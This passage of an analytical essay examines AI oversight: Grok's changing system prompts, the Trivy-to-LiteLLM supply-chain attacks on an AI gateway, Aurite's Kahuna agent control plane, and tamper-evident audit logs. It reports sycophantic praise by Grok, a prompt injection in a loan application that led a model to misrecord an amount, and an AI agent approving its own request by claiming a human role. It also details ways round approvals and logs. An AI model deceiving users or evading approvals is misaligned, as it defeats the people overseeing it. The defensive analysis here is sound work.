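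In November 2025, Grok on X claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk attributed this to questions designed to provoke bad answers. In The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, a reporter asked the private version of Grok for the same comparison, and it said James had the better physique. The public prompts, which xAI had updated three days earlier, didn't clearly explain the praise, and they included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs. Comparisons like this can reveal a mismatch, but not whether it comes from a hidden instruction, the model's training or the posts that Grok was reading.

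The AI Futures Project relies on the law to deter a company from publishing a false prompt. It argues that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that employees who know of a secret prompt could report it if the law protected whistleblowers. This is a reasonable defense against deliberate falsification but a weaker one against neglect, because a company can let its published prompt go out of date without lying about it.

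xAI may have done just that. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, still gave November 18, 2025, as the date of the last change to Grok's prompts. Other files on the page had changed that month, and a release list on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page shows that the company had introduced a new model, Grok 4.6, in August. Either the same prompts had served for ten months, or the public file no longer described what Grok was running. The second seems much likelier.

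xAI would make a firmer commitment by publishing a hash of the complete prompt in a public append-only log, like those used in Certificate Transparency, each time the prompt changed. A court or auditor could later demand the matching text. But the company's own servers would calculate the hash, so an outsider would have to inspect them to confirm that it came from the prompt in use.

### What users can ask of an owner

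There is a good case that xAI's owner was entitled to make the July changes. Every chatbot company has to decide how its product should answer, and somebody must have the final say. A newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line, but a typesetter has no right to slip a sentence onto the front page. xAI also published the July 6 lines, so critics could read them within days, and people who disliked the result could use another chatbot. Platformer quotes the writer Max Read, who argues that an AI we know how to control deserves the same suspicion as any newspaper or cable channel.

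Who approved the edit makes little difference to users, though. A person who asked Grok about political violence in May and again in July could get different answers and see no sign that the instructions had changed. Platformer objects to AI products that change constantly without their users' awareness, and notes that people on X had been asking Grok to settle their arguments. xAI also advertised Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", but users can't judge that claim if they can't see what the company told Grok to conclude.

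These positions can be reconciled, because users need a record of changes but not the power to veto them. The company already keeps such a record for its contract with users. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) are dated and link to the previous version. Some instructions may be too dangerous to publish, such as a list of bomb-making methods that the chatbot must never reveal. The AI Futures Project would let companies redact such passages if they explain why and give the public a reason to trust the redaction.

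The owner can also decide to stop keeping the record. After the May incident, a journalist asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk, and it replied that the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply is worthless as evidence of what happened in May, but it describes the problem accurately. Employees have to follow review rules because the owner backs those rules, and nobody inside the company can make the owner follow them.

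Any duty to keep publishing would therefore have to come from outside the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight AI developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their leading products in late 2025. Anthropic's disclosure covered its website and mobile apps but not the interface it sells to developers. The European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Such a report would need a dated history of the prompt to help someone investigate an incident like those of 2025, since xAI changed Grok's prompt at least three times in July alone.

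Courts can order a company to hand over records it has not published. In December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that warnings from staff went unheeded. If the case goes forward, the state could seek the internal records of those warnings, which would not appear in a public file of prompts.

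## A security scanner used to reach an AI gateway: Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026

Grok misbehaved because somebody changed its instructions. A company can also lose control of an oversight tool without anyone changing its settings, because the tool is usually software the company downloads from someone else. In March 2026, attackers hid malicious code in Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws. They apparently used the code to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a gateway that controls how organizations use AI models, and then released two malicious versions of it.

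### What the two tools can reach

Trivy is a free, open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Programmers usually run it in a build system, the servers that test, package and publish new code. A build system holds secrets, such as the access tokens that let it publish. A scanner running there can often read all of them, although it needs few or none to look for flaws.

LiteLLM is a gateway between an organization's programs and the companies that supply AI models. DevToCash's *Run a LiteLLM Proxy on Kubernetes as the LLM Gateway* (2026) describes a setup in which each AI agent gets a "virtual key" with a list of permitted models, a limit on its request rate and a monthly budget. When the budget runs out, the gateway returns an error. Only the gateway holds the real keys to the suppliers' accounts, so a misbehaving agent can't leak them, but an attacker who takes control of the gateway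 gets all of them.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Trivy's maintainers disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced their credentials, but they missed some and did not cancel the old ones all at once. According to the official vulnerability record for CVE-2026-33634, MITRE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and an attacker who still had a working token could have used it to read the new secrets as the maintainers created them.

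The attackers attacked again on March 19, at about 17:43 UTC. Many organizations run Trivy through a GitHub component called trivy-action, which they request by a version label such as 0.34.2. Anyone with enough access can point a label at different code. The attackers pointed 76 of trivy-action's 77 labels, and all seven labels of a related component, at malicious code. An organization using one of those labels would run the attackers' code at its next build, even if it had changed nothing itself. The attackers also published a malicious new version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

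The script behind the moved labels had 204 lines. Roughly the first half stole secrets and the rest was the genuine scanner, so programmers saw the report they expected. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-33634*, the malicious scanner was online for about three hours and the trivy-action labels for about twelve. On March 22 the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions, which stayed online for about ten hours.

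LiteLLM's build system used Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give their understanding of what happened. The build did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and it ran the scanner in the same environment as the publishing steps. That environment stored LiteLLM's publishing credentials as permanent secrets, and the malicious version of Trivy copied them.

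At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The later version also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even when the program doesn't use LiteLLM.

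A bug made that file keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is how researchers at FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. That is hard to know, but a fault in the intruders' software exposed them before any audit did, as in Athens. The attackers then used maintainers' accounts to close the public report of the problem as "not planned". Somebody had done something similar during the March 19 attack. StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* notes that the discussion disclosing Trivy's earlier break-in disappeared from GitHub during that attack.

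LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that organizations running the official LiteLLM gateway image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies to specific versions. The attack affected people who installed the package themselves without specifying a version, or who installed another AI tool that fetched LiteLLM automatically.

### How long, and how many?

LiteLLM said the malicious packages were online for "about 40 minutes", and many reports repeated the figure. It can't be right if the other reported times are, because 40 minutes would have ended at 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch found the malware. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and says the first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after upload.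 PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. The count includes repeat downloads by the same build systems, so the number of affected organizations was far smaller. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest.

In August 2026, security firms analyzed a collection of stolen files and estimated the damage. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Hudson Rock found 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains, while CloudSEK estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organizations and 434,000 build pipelines. The 433,909 and 434,000 figures are almost certainly counts of the same files, because SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as captured files. One pipeline can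 leave many files, so the number of pipelines is probably much lower. Hudson Rock's archive included 118,829 memory dumps from build machines, and one pipeline may have produced several of them.

StepSecurity reported a lower count of 78,330 secrets across 2,186 organizations, according to Corgea (2026). The gap may be because firms can match files to organizations in different ways. CloudSEK cautions that its figures are a reconstruction and need independent checking, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

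SOCRadar found that 95% of the 2,500 organizations were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, which leaves about 125 that first appeared afterward. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come through Trivy, although the headlines attributed all of it to LiteLLM. The LiteLLM compromise could still have affected more than 125 organizations, since one that lost secrets through Trivy on March 20 could have lost more through LiteLLM on March 24.

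CISA added the case to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on March 26, and GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists April 9 as the deadline for action. By then the malicious versions had been gone for two weeks, but stolen passwords still worked unless their owners had changed them.

### Accurate logs of a hostile program

The March attackers did not need to tamper with LiteLLM's logs, whereas the Athens intruders had to disable the transaction log. A complete build log would have shown Trivy starting, reading its environment and finishing its scan, all of which the build system permitted. PyPI's record would have accurately shown that someone with a valid token uploaded version 1.82.7. Even if LiteLLM had put both records into a hash chain and sent the chain head to a witness every minute, the witness would only have helped preserve an accurate record of permitted actions.

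Version labels have the same weakness. They sit outside GitHub's hash chain, so the attackers moved them without breaking any links. The format accepts whatever its user enters, so they could also copy the author, date and description of each original change onto its malicious replacement. Aqua later found signs of the forgery. Some changes were dated 2021 or 2022 but followed directly from one made in March 2026, and they lacked the signatures that GitHub had put on the originals.

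An auditor would have needed a log that recorded the hash of the code that ran, because two different programs were both labeled "trivy-action 0.34.2". A list of the build machine's outgoing connections, kept on a separate machine, would also have helped, because the malware in Trivy sent the data it stole to a misspelled version of Aqua's web address.

Reconciliation could have caught the malicious LiteLLM releases within minutes. The attackers uploaded them straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process, and the public source code stayed clean. A script comparing PyPI's list of versions with LiteLLM's list of releases would have found 1.82.7 only on PyPI's list. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, also treats a mismatch between the source code and the published package as the warning sign.

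### What would have stopped the March attack

The most direct protection is to request the exact code by its hash. An organization that had done this with a known good version of trivy-action would have kept getting that version wherever the labels pointed. GitHub also lets maintainers make a release immutable, which is supposed to stop its label from moving. Only label 0.35.0 stayed in place on March 19. Aqua credits immutability in one passage, but in another it explains that the label already pointed to the code on which the attackers built their malware, so moving it might have drawn attention. The poisoned labels also had an "Immutable" badge on GitHub, perhaps because the attackers had locked them after moving them, which would have kept them pointing to malware.

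A pinned version also misses later security fixes, so somebody has to update it. PyPI recommends a waiting period, such as refusing any package less than three days old. That would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, which were available for only hours, but it relies on other people installing new versions sooner and noticing a problem. The wait also delays urgent fixes, though some update tools skip it for those.

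Short-lived credentials would have made the theft much less useful. The last malicious copy of Trivy listed in the maintainers' advisory went offline at about 01:40 on March 23, so unless LiteLLM's build had saved an earlier copy, the attackers held the publishing token for at least 33 hours before using it. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, the build system gets a new, short-lived token for each release. But malware running during a release could use the token immediately, and an attacker who controls the release process can request a new one.

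Removing the scanner's privileges would probably have been enough to protect LiteLLM in March. If Trivy had run in an isolated environment with no publishing credentials, it would have had none to steal. But even in isolation, a compromised scanner can read the source code and report a dangerous flaw as harmless, and it may need a password to scan private software.

Signed build provenance is a statement, signed by the build system, that identifies the source code and process that produced a file. The March uploads would have lacked a valid statement because they bypassed the build system. PyPI describes a missing statement as a signal that users can detect, so provenance protects only those who check it. Some governance planes do not, including Kahuna, the subject of the next section, whose designers acknowledge that it does not check provenance at run time.

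### The October attack

LiteLLM adopted most of these measures. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) lists isolated security scans, a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing and signed gateway images. Then, on October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

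Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake in May, when somebody at LiteLLM put a file containing an administrator's key in a public repository. Staff noticed within hours, deleted the file and noted that the key needed canceling, but nobody canceled it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter an internal system for running AI agents, where they found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account. The agents needed a token to propose changes to code, but this one allowed almost any action, and the attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers.

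LiteLLM's release process would build only from its official account, BerriAI. The attacker wrote a change that let it build from any account, but GitHub blocked the change because it lacked the required approval. The attacker used the owner's token to override the block, then had the pipeline build from a lookalike account called Berri-AI. A provenance statement that named only the pipeline would still have been genuine. To reveal the switch, the statement would also have had to name the source account, and a reader would have had to notice the extra hyphen.

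Separation of duties also failed. Releases normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to speed up releases, the company had let any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's, so the log would have shown the two accounts the rule required.

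After the attack, LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key. There is no longer a key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still produce a valid signature.

The attacker did leave traces. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that the programs that stole the tokens had run in LiteLLM's GitHub repository about a week and a half before the malicious release. An alert on unfamiliar programs there might have given the company that long to respond. Jensen and Wang also point out that the owner's token could have removed the office-device rule altogether. They believe the attacker used two engineers' tokens instead because changing the rules would have left more noticeable entries in the audit log. If they are right, restoring the rule would have forced the attacker to do something that a person watching the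 log could recognize, though it would not have made the attack impossible.

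## A control plane that governs its own agents: Aurite's Kahuna

The attacker who hijacked LiteLLM's releases in October 2026 used an owner's token to override a rule that bound everyone else. Similarly, oversight systems are often built to exempt their own maintenance programs from the checks that customers' programs must pass. Jiten Oswal and John Cadeddu of Aurite AI think most products work this way. Their paper *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes Kahuna, a control plane that puts its own AI agents through the same checks as its customers' agents.

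### One path for every agent

Before a customer's agent sends an email or pays a refund, it calls Kahuna. Both sides prove their identity, the agent with a credential that lasts only minutes. Kahuna issues the credential after checking things the agent can't choose, such as where it is running and under which service account. A policy engine then compares the request with the customer's rules and refuses it unless a rule permits it. The same call checks whether somebody has used the kill switch to stop the agent. Kahuna writes the decision to a signed hash chain, which the customer can export and verify with a separate program that doesn't involve Aurite's servers.

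Kahuna's internal agents do privileged work on customers' data. One reads the signed records, another delivers them to the customer's security monitoring system, and a third reconciles identity data. They get credentials from the same identity service, make the same authorization call, are subject to the same kill switch and write to the same chain. If somebody hijacked the delivery agent and told it to change an identity record, Kahuna should refuse and log the attempt, provided no rule permits the change.

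The internal agents have their own set of rules, called a policy namespace. Without it, a customer's loosely worded rule might authorize an internal action, or a strict one might stop Kahuna from doing its job. Because a namespace is only a label, a customer's agent could still request an internal action by name. Kahuna also checks the connection's credential and accepts internal actions only from internal agents.

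Oswal and Cadeddu take this as evidence that the controls are general enough to cover Kahuna itself, but not as evidence that they are correct, since "a flawed mechanism applied to oneself is still flawed". Aurite presumably also writes the rules for its internal agents. If so, the arrangement restrains a hijacked agent much more than it restrains Aurite.

Human administrators instead log in to a console that sends their changes to a management interface. Every authorization decision about an agent goes into the chain, but Oswal and Cadeddu do not say whether administrators' edits do.

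In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, a companion paper on Kahuna, Oswal (2026) describes how a single edit can change what agents disclose. Kahuna keeps a table of which details of an action may leave the customer's software. It might pass on the domain of an email's recipient, for instance, but withhold the subject line. If an administrator reclassifies the subject line in the console, every agent starts disclosing it at once, without any code review. The change doesn't cause Kahuna to refuse any action, so no refusal alerts anyone to it.

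The chain contains indirect traces of such an edit. Each record points to the version of the action's definition that applied, and Kahuna records any mismatch between the agent's table and the server's. An auditor could tell that a definition had changed between two entries, but would need another source to find out who changed it. Customers can set a cap inside their own software that no console edit can loosen, but it is off by default.

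### Status and costs

Aurite runs Kahuna in a small number of private pilots, and Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured outcomes. They do describe the delays it adds. Each action has to wait for a network round trip, a policy check and a write to storage. If Kahuna also signed every entry before answering, requests would have to wait for one another, because each entry needs the hash of the one before. Kahuna could answer once the entry is safely in a queue and sign it shortly afterward, but then somebody could alter the entry undetected before it is signed.

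Every governed program also needs a helper program to fetch its credentials, which Oswal and Cadeddu call their largest obstacle to adoption. A governed agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents can reuse most of it. Agents may not act without Kahuna's approval, so an outage stops all of them, presumably including the internal agents that might help with repairs. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend simpler checks inside the agent when it can take only a few fixed actions, it works within one organization, and no outsider will ever need to be convinced of what it did.

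### Logging a change to the refund limit

Suppose a control plane like Kahuna did chain its administrators' edits. At the refund company, the account admin-7 raises the limit from $1,000 to $10,000 on a Friday evening, and admin-3 approves. The plane writes entry 412, shown here with invented, shortened fingerprints.

| Field | Content of entry 412 |
|---|---|
| Time | October 2, 2026, 18:04 |
| Action | Change refund policy |
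| Actor | admin-7 |
| Approver | admin-3 |
| Fingerprint of old policy | 5be1… |
| Fingerprint of new policy | c07a… |

The general rule for the chain is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous link, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. If the link for entry 411 is 8d42…, the plane joins 8d42… to the text of entry 412 and hashes the result:

h₄₁₂ = H(8d42… ‖ e₄₁₂) = e19f…

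The plane then signs e19f… with its secret key. Entry 413 will build on e19f… in the same way. The plane has to put each entry in a standard format before hashing it, because even an extra space would change the hash.

The policy fingerprints show which rules were in force without storing their text in the log. An auditor with a copy of the new policy can hash it and confirm that it gives c07a…. But a fingerprint hides little when the text has few possible versions. Someone who knew the policy's wording but not its dollar limit could hash it with every whole-dollar limit up to $100,000 and see which one matched.

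Recording the old fingerprint helps reveal unlogged edits. It should match the new fingerprint in the previous entry that changed the same policy. If it doesn't, somebody changed the policy in between without logging it.

### Four ways to cheat

The table shows which kinds of tampering an auditor would catch. Each column adds to the evidence in the one before.

| What the administrator does | Auditor has the log and public key | Also has an earlier copy of the chain head | Also has an independent record |
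|---|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 412 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Deletes the newest entries, 412 to 415 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Rewrites everything from 412 on and signs it again | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Raises the limit without logging it | Missed | Missed | Caught if the record covers the change or its effects |

If admin-7 replaces the actor's name in entry 412, the entry no longer hashes to e19f…. Without the signing key, admin-7 can't hide the edit by recalculating the later links, because the old signatures won't match the new hashes. Anyone with the public key, such as a customer or regulator, can detect the edit.

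Deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter log in which every remaining link and signature is valid. Tallam tested this with a small implementation of the five-plane architecture, deleting one randomly chosen record in each of 2,000 trials. Checking the hash chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions and missed those that removed the last record. Also checking a separately attested chain head exposed all the deletions.

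The 88.2% figure depends on the length of the logs. A random deletion goes undetected when it hits the last record, which happens one time in n for a log of n records, so the result implies logs of about eight or nine records. In a log of a million, a random deletion would almost always be detected. But an administrator who wants to hide what happened an hour ago can choose to delete the end of the log, where the deletion would go undetected.

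A developer can overlook this weakness even while testing for tampering. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a logging and approval system for AI agents. Its tests removed pieces from the middle of a log, and the system detected every removal. A log cut off at the end still passed until Arslan added a check of the signature on the full list of pieces. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for controlling agents' runs, the verifier reports separately whether the links are intact, whether the head matches a copy kept elsewhere, and whether the log accounts for every attempt.

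Rewriting and re-signing the log requires access to the signing key. Kahuna keeps its keys in a key-management service that never releases them, so an intruder can't copy them, but somebody with permission to request signatures can still use them. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the log, and that only someone holding an earlier export would have evidence of it. That evidence would be strong, because two different versions of entry 412 signed with the same key prove that somebody with access to the key signed both, though they don't show who.

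A witness can hold the earlier chain head for customers who don't keep exports. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), witnesses can also check each entry's sequence number and previous hash before countersigning it.

The company has to send the chain head outside before anyone tampers with the log. If it does this at midnight, admin-7 can raise the limit at 18:04, have an accomplice collect a refund at 18:10, and delete the entries at 18:15. The midnight head will then match the shortened log. Sending the head out after every administrative action would narrow this gap, and most companies change their policies rarely enough for this to be practical.

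An administrator who edits the policy store directly bypasses the chain. The company can check for this by comparing the fingerprint of the live policy with the latest one in the log. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), an open-source governance layer, similarly hashes 18 of an agent's settings and monitors them for changes after approval. Such a check works only while the change is in place. If admin-7 restores the old limit before anyone compares the fingerprints, they will match, but the bank will still have a record of a $9,000 refund that exceeded the logged limit.

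The plane could also require a change to be logged before it takes effect. Janus computes each task's state entirely from its log, so an event missing from the log has no effect on that state. A policy store built the same way would read the refund limit from the latest valid entry and ignore an unlogged edit. Someone who controlled the decision software could still make it ignore the limit.

### Keys that change after every entry

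*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, shows how to protect old log entries from an intruder who takes over the logging machine. The machine starts with a secret key, A₀, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. Cryptographers call this forward security.

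Suppose an intruder takes over just before entry 500 and finds A₅₀₀. The intruder can compute every later key and forge any entry from 500 on. Changing entry 412 would require A₄₁₂, which the machine has erased, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash. The intruder could delete everything from entry 412 on but couldn't write a valid replacement, so the log would stop at 411. The trusted machine would detect the deletion if it had a record showing that the log should be longer.

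None of this works against a keeper who was dishonest from the start. A keeper who ran the logging machine on its first day could have copied A₀ before the machine erased it. The keeper could then use that copy to compute A₄₁₂, rewrite the entry, and give it a code that the trusted machine accepts. An outsider can't confirm that the keeper kept no copy unless the keys are stored in tamper-resistant hardware that the outsider trusts more than the keeper. Forward security would therefore have been more useful against LiteLLM's October attacker, who arrived partway through, than against a corrupt administrator who had been there from the start.

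Quadri places KYA's log in the Schneier–Kelsey class, but the published formula uses one unchanging key for the whole chain, and the operator holds it. The same key creates and checks the codes, so anyone able to verify the log could also forge it. Quadri writes in one passage that not even the operator can rewrite the record afterward, which can't be right if the operator has the key. Elsewhere, the paper's threat model assumes that the operator is trustworthy.

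### Running the decisions again

Oswal describes Kahuna's offline verifier as checking signatures and links, so a log can pass verification and still contain wrong decisions. If someone tampered with the decision engine to allow a $50,000 refund despite a $10,000 limit, the log would show the request and the answer "allow", and it would still pass verification.

Tallam suggests checking the engine by repeating its work. The engine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result. An auditor can therefore run the recorded request, identity and rules through a clean copy of the engine and compare the results. In the refund example, the clean copy would return "deny", revealing the tampering. Tallam adds that the log's integrity must rest on something outside the engine. Otherwise a corrupted engine could record the refund as $5,000, and its result would look correct.

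Janus does this in practice. Arslan tested it on an imaginary lending desk with 50 invented applications, where a language model recommended loans and a separate program enforced a limit of €5,000. When the model's instructions left out the limit, it recommended six loans above €5,000, and the separate program refused all six. Afterward an auditing program reproduced all 178 recorded verdicts from that run without calling the model again. Arslan points out that a three-line check would have stopped the same loans, but Janus also kept a record that let somebody else confirm why each one was refused.

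An audit that repeats each decision separately can miss a fault that spans two of them. Janus originally tied a person's approval to an attempt at a task, not to the amount involved. A participant could get approval for 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 and go ahead. The log showed an approval for 100 followed by permission for 1,000,000, but the audit accepted both records because each was valid on its own. Arslan found the fault while designing the lending experiment, after Janus had passed every check in its own development process. Later reviews found five ways around the first fix.

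A repeated decision is also only as good as the rules and facts in the log. If admin-7 raises the limit to $100,000 and logs the change properly, a clean engine will agree that a $90,000 refund was allowed. And in one of Arslan's tests, an instruction hidden in a loan application led the model to record a request for €40,000 as €4,000, which a second run would simply repeat. (A later section deals with logs that are false when written.)

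### Which actions belong in the chain

The cases so far suggest a list of administrative actions that a governance plane should chain.

| Action | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Editing a policy | One edit affects every later decision, and an auditor can't repeat those decisions without knowing which version applied |
| Granting or removing a role | An administrator can create a second account and use it to approve the first one's changes |
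| Creating, replacing or canceling a key | An auditor has to know which signatures were valid on which dates |
| Using an emergency override | It skips the usual approval, so later review may be the only check left |
| Pausing, restarting or deleting part of the log | A pause hides everything that happens during it |
| Reading or exporting the log | A spy can learn who is under surveillance without changing anything |
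| Updating the plane's software | A new version can change decisions while the policy stays the same |

Requirement 10 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, comes close to this list. Companies that handle card data must log everything done by anyone with administrative access, all access to the audit logs, changes to accounts and credentials, and any starting, stopping or pausing of the logs. They must also keep the logs for at least a year, whereas Vodafone's exchanges kept theirs for five days. But the standard lets a company store the logs on its own central server and protect them with software that raises an alert when they change. It doesn't require a hash chain or an outside witness, so an administrator who controlled both the server and the alerts could defeat this protection.

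NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, largely lets each organization decide which events to log. Its AU-9 control requires organizations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. The word "unauthorized" leaves a gap, because an administrator may be authorized to manage the log. Optional additions to AU-9 narrow the gap by having organizations store records on a physically separate system, protect them cryptographically, or require two people to approve a deletion. Another control, AC-5, requires separation of duties, and its guidance recommends that the people who administer access controls not also administer the audit function.

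Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, defines the log's format in much more detail. But the 12 kinds of governance event it requires, such as a blocked tool call or a failed identity check, are about agents. None covers editing a policy, making somebody an administrator or replacing a key, although companies may add their own kinds. A separate list of events does include raising an agent's privileges and clearing out old audit data.

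The draft's hash also covers the time, agent, action and outcome but not the approver or policy version, which are among the fields that matter most for administrators. Admin-7 could therefore replace admin-3's name in entry 412 without breaking the chain. Microsoft warns readers about this and plans to fix it in version 1.1. Until then, a company could copy the approver's name into the general data field, which the hash covers. The current toolkit doesn't send its commitments to any outside system, so it provides no earlier chain head to check a rewritten log against.

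Microsoft also requires that logging never hold up a decision. Events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and when the queue is full the software discards the oldest. After five failed export attempts, it stops trying for 60 seconds, and a system producing more than about 17 events a second would start to lose some during that pause. The software counts the lost events, but an auditor can't tell from the count whether any of them was a policy change. If the software discards an event before linking it to the chain, the chain will show no gap.

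The opposite rule makes more sense for administrative actions, so that no change takes effect until its entry is safely stored. Janus applies this rule to agents' actions, and in Arslan's tests the typical delay under light load was 5 to 13 milliseconds, too short for someone raising a refund limit to notice.

### Making a second approval count

The approval in entry 412 is worth little if admin-3 is another account belonging to the same person, or if either administrator can edit the log. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a work-in-progress internet standards draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) separate whoever keeps the record from whoever appears in it. They warn that combining the two roles makes collusion possible, and suggest an independent recorder or an outside log. Kahuna's management server both writes the log and runs the background verifier,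 so an independent check depends on customers exporting the records and verifying them.

Janus shows how a two-person rule can fail in software. It compares the approver with the person listed as starting the task, but nobody verifies that name, so the check "stops an honest mistake and not a liar", in Arslan's words. An outside reviewer then found a worse problem by having an AI agent answer a request for human approval under the strictest settings. The agent used its own name and key and claimed the required role. Janus accepted the answer and the audit raised no alarm, because the software checked the claimed role but not whether the approver was a person. Arslan has since fixed this.

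For the refund limit, admin-3 should log in separately and sign a statement containing both policy fingerprints, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different limit. The company should also check its list of administrators against a source outside the identity service, such as payroll, to find any accounts that belong to the same person.

Requiring two people for everything would be dangerous, because one administrator should be able to stop an agent that starts paying out fraudulent refunds at 3 a.m. A sensible compromise is to let one person tighten a rule but require two to loosen it. An attacker with one administrator's access could then block legitimate work but couldn't loosen a rule to release money. Quadri applies a related principle in KYA, where customers can make the default risk weights stricter but never more lenient. However, KYA's platform administrators are exempt from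 this restriction, and Quadri puts a compromised platform administrator outside the threat model.

### A verifier that checked nothing

Kahuna has a background verifier that is supposed to recheck the chain's signatures and links regularly. For fifty days it verified nothing while reporting that it was ready. That was roughly half the time between May 2026, when Aurite began developing the system, and August 25, the date of the paper.

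Oswal and Cadeddu trace the failure to a status signal that depended on the absence of errors. The verifier examined no entries, so it found no errors and looked healthy. They found the same flaw in a list of alerts that nothing evaluated and in a readiness check that could never fail. The record-export software had a related fault and now marks an export as incomplete unless it can establish that the export is complete.

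A similar mistake affected Kahuna's automated tests. According to Oswal, 49 checks compared a generated table with one that a programmer had written by hand. After somebody deleted the handwritten table, the checks compared the generated table with itself, so they all passed. Aurite replaced them with checks against expected values written by hand.

*Bounded Loops* warns against a verifier that reports success when it could not determine whether a log was intact. A safer status report would give the number of entries checked and the hash of the latest one, so a verifier that had checked nothing would report zero entries. The operator can also test the verifier by altering one entry in a copy of the log and seeing whether it detects the change. Arslan tested Janus in a similar way, putting each bug back to confirm that the new test would fail. In three cases the test still passed, and each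 investigation found another problem.

Customers who ran the offline verifier on their own exports would not have needed Aurite's background verifier during those fifty days. They would have to test their copy with a forged entry too, since a verifier that never reports a failure can't be used to check the log.

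## Public logs that check certificate authorities: Certificate Transparency

Kahuna's customers can verify the records they export, but the public can't see them. Certificate Transparency is a more open system, in which certificate authorities (the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites) publish the certificates they issue in logs that anyone can download. Transparency.dev's *And that’s a wrap!* (2025), a report on a conference of people who build and run such logs, describes Certificate Transparency as the longest-established system of its kind.

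### Who vouches for a website

When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor intercepting the connection. The bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain name. A certificate authority, or CA, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser has a list of CAs it trusts, called a root store, and shows a warning if none of them vouches for a site's certificate.

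A CA does for the web roughly what the identity service does for the refund company, and someone who controls a CA can pass off a stranger as the bank. Browsers generally accept a certificate for any site from any CA on the list, so the bank can't protect itself just by choosing a good CA. Chrome's list covers 43 owners (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). To use an invented figure, if each owner had a 1% chance of a serious break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 35%.

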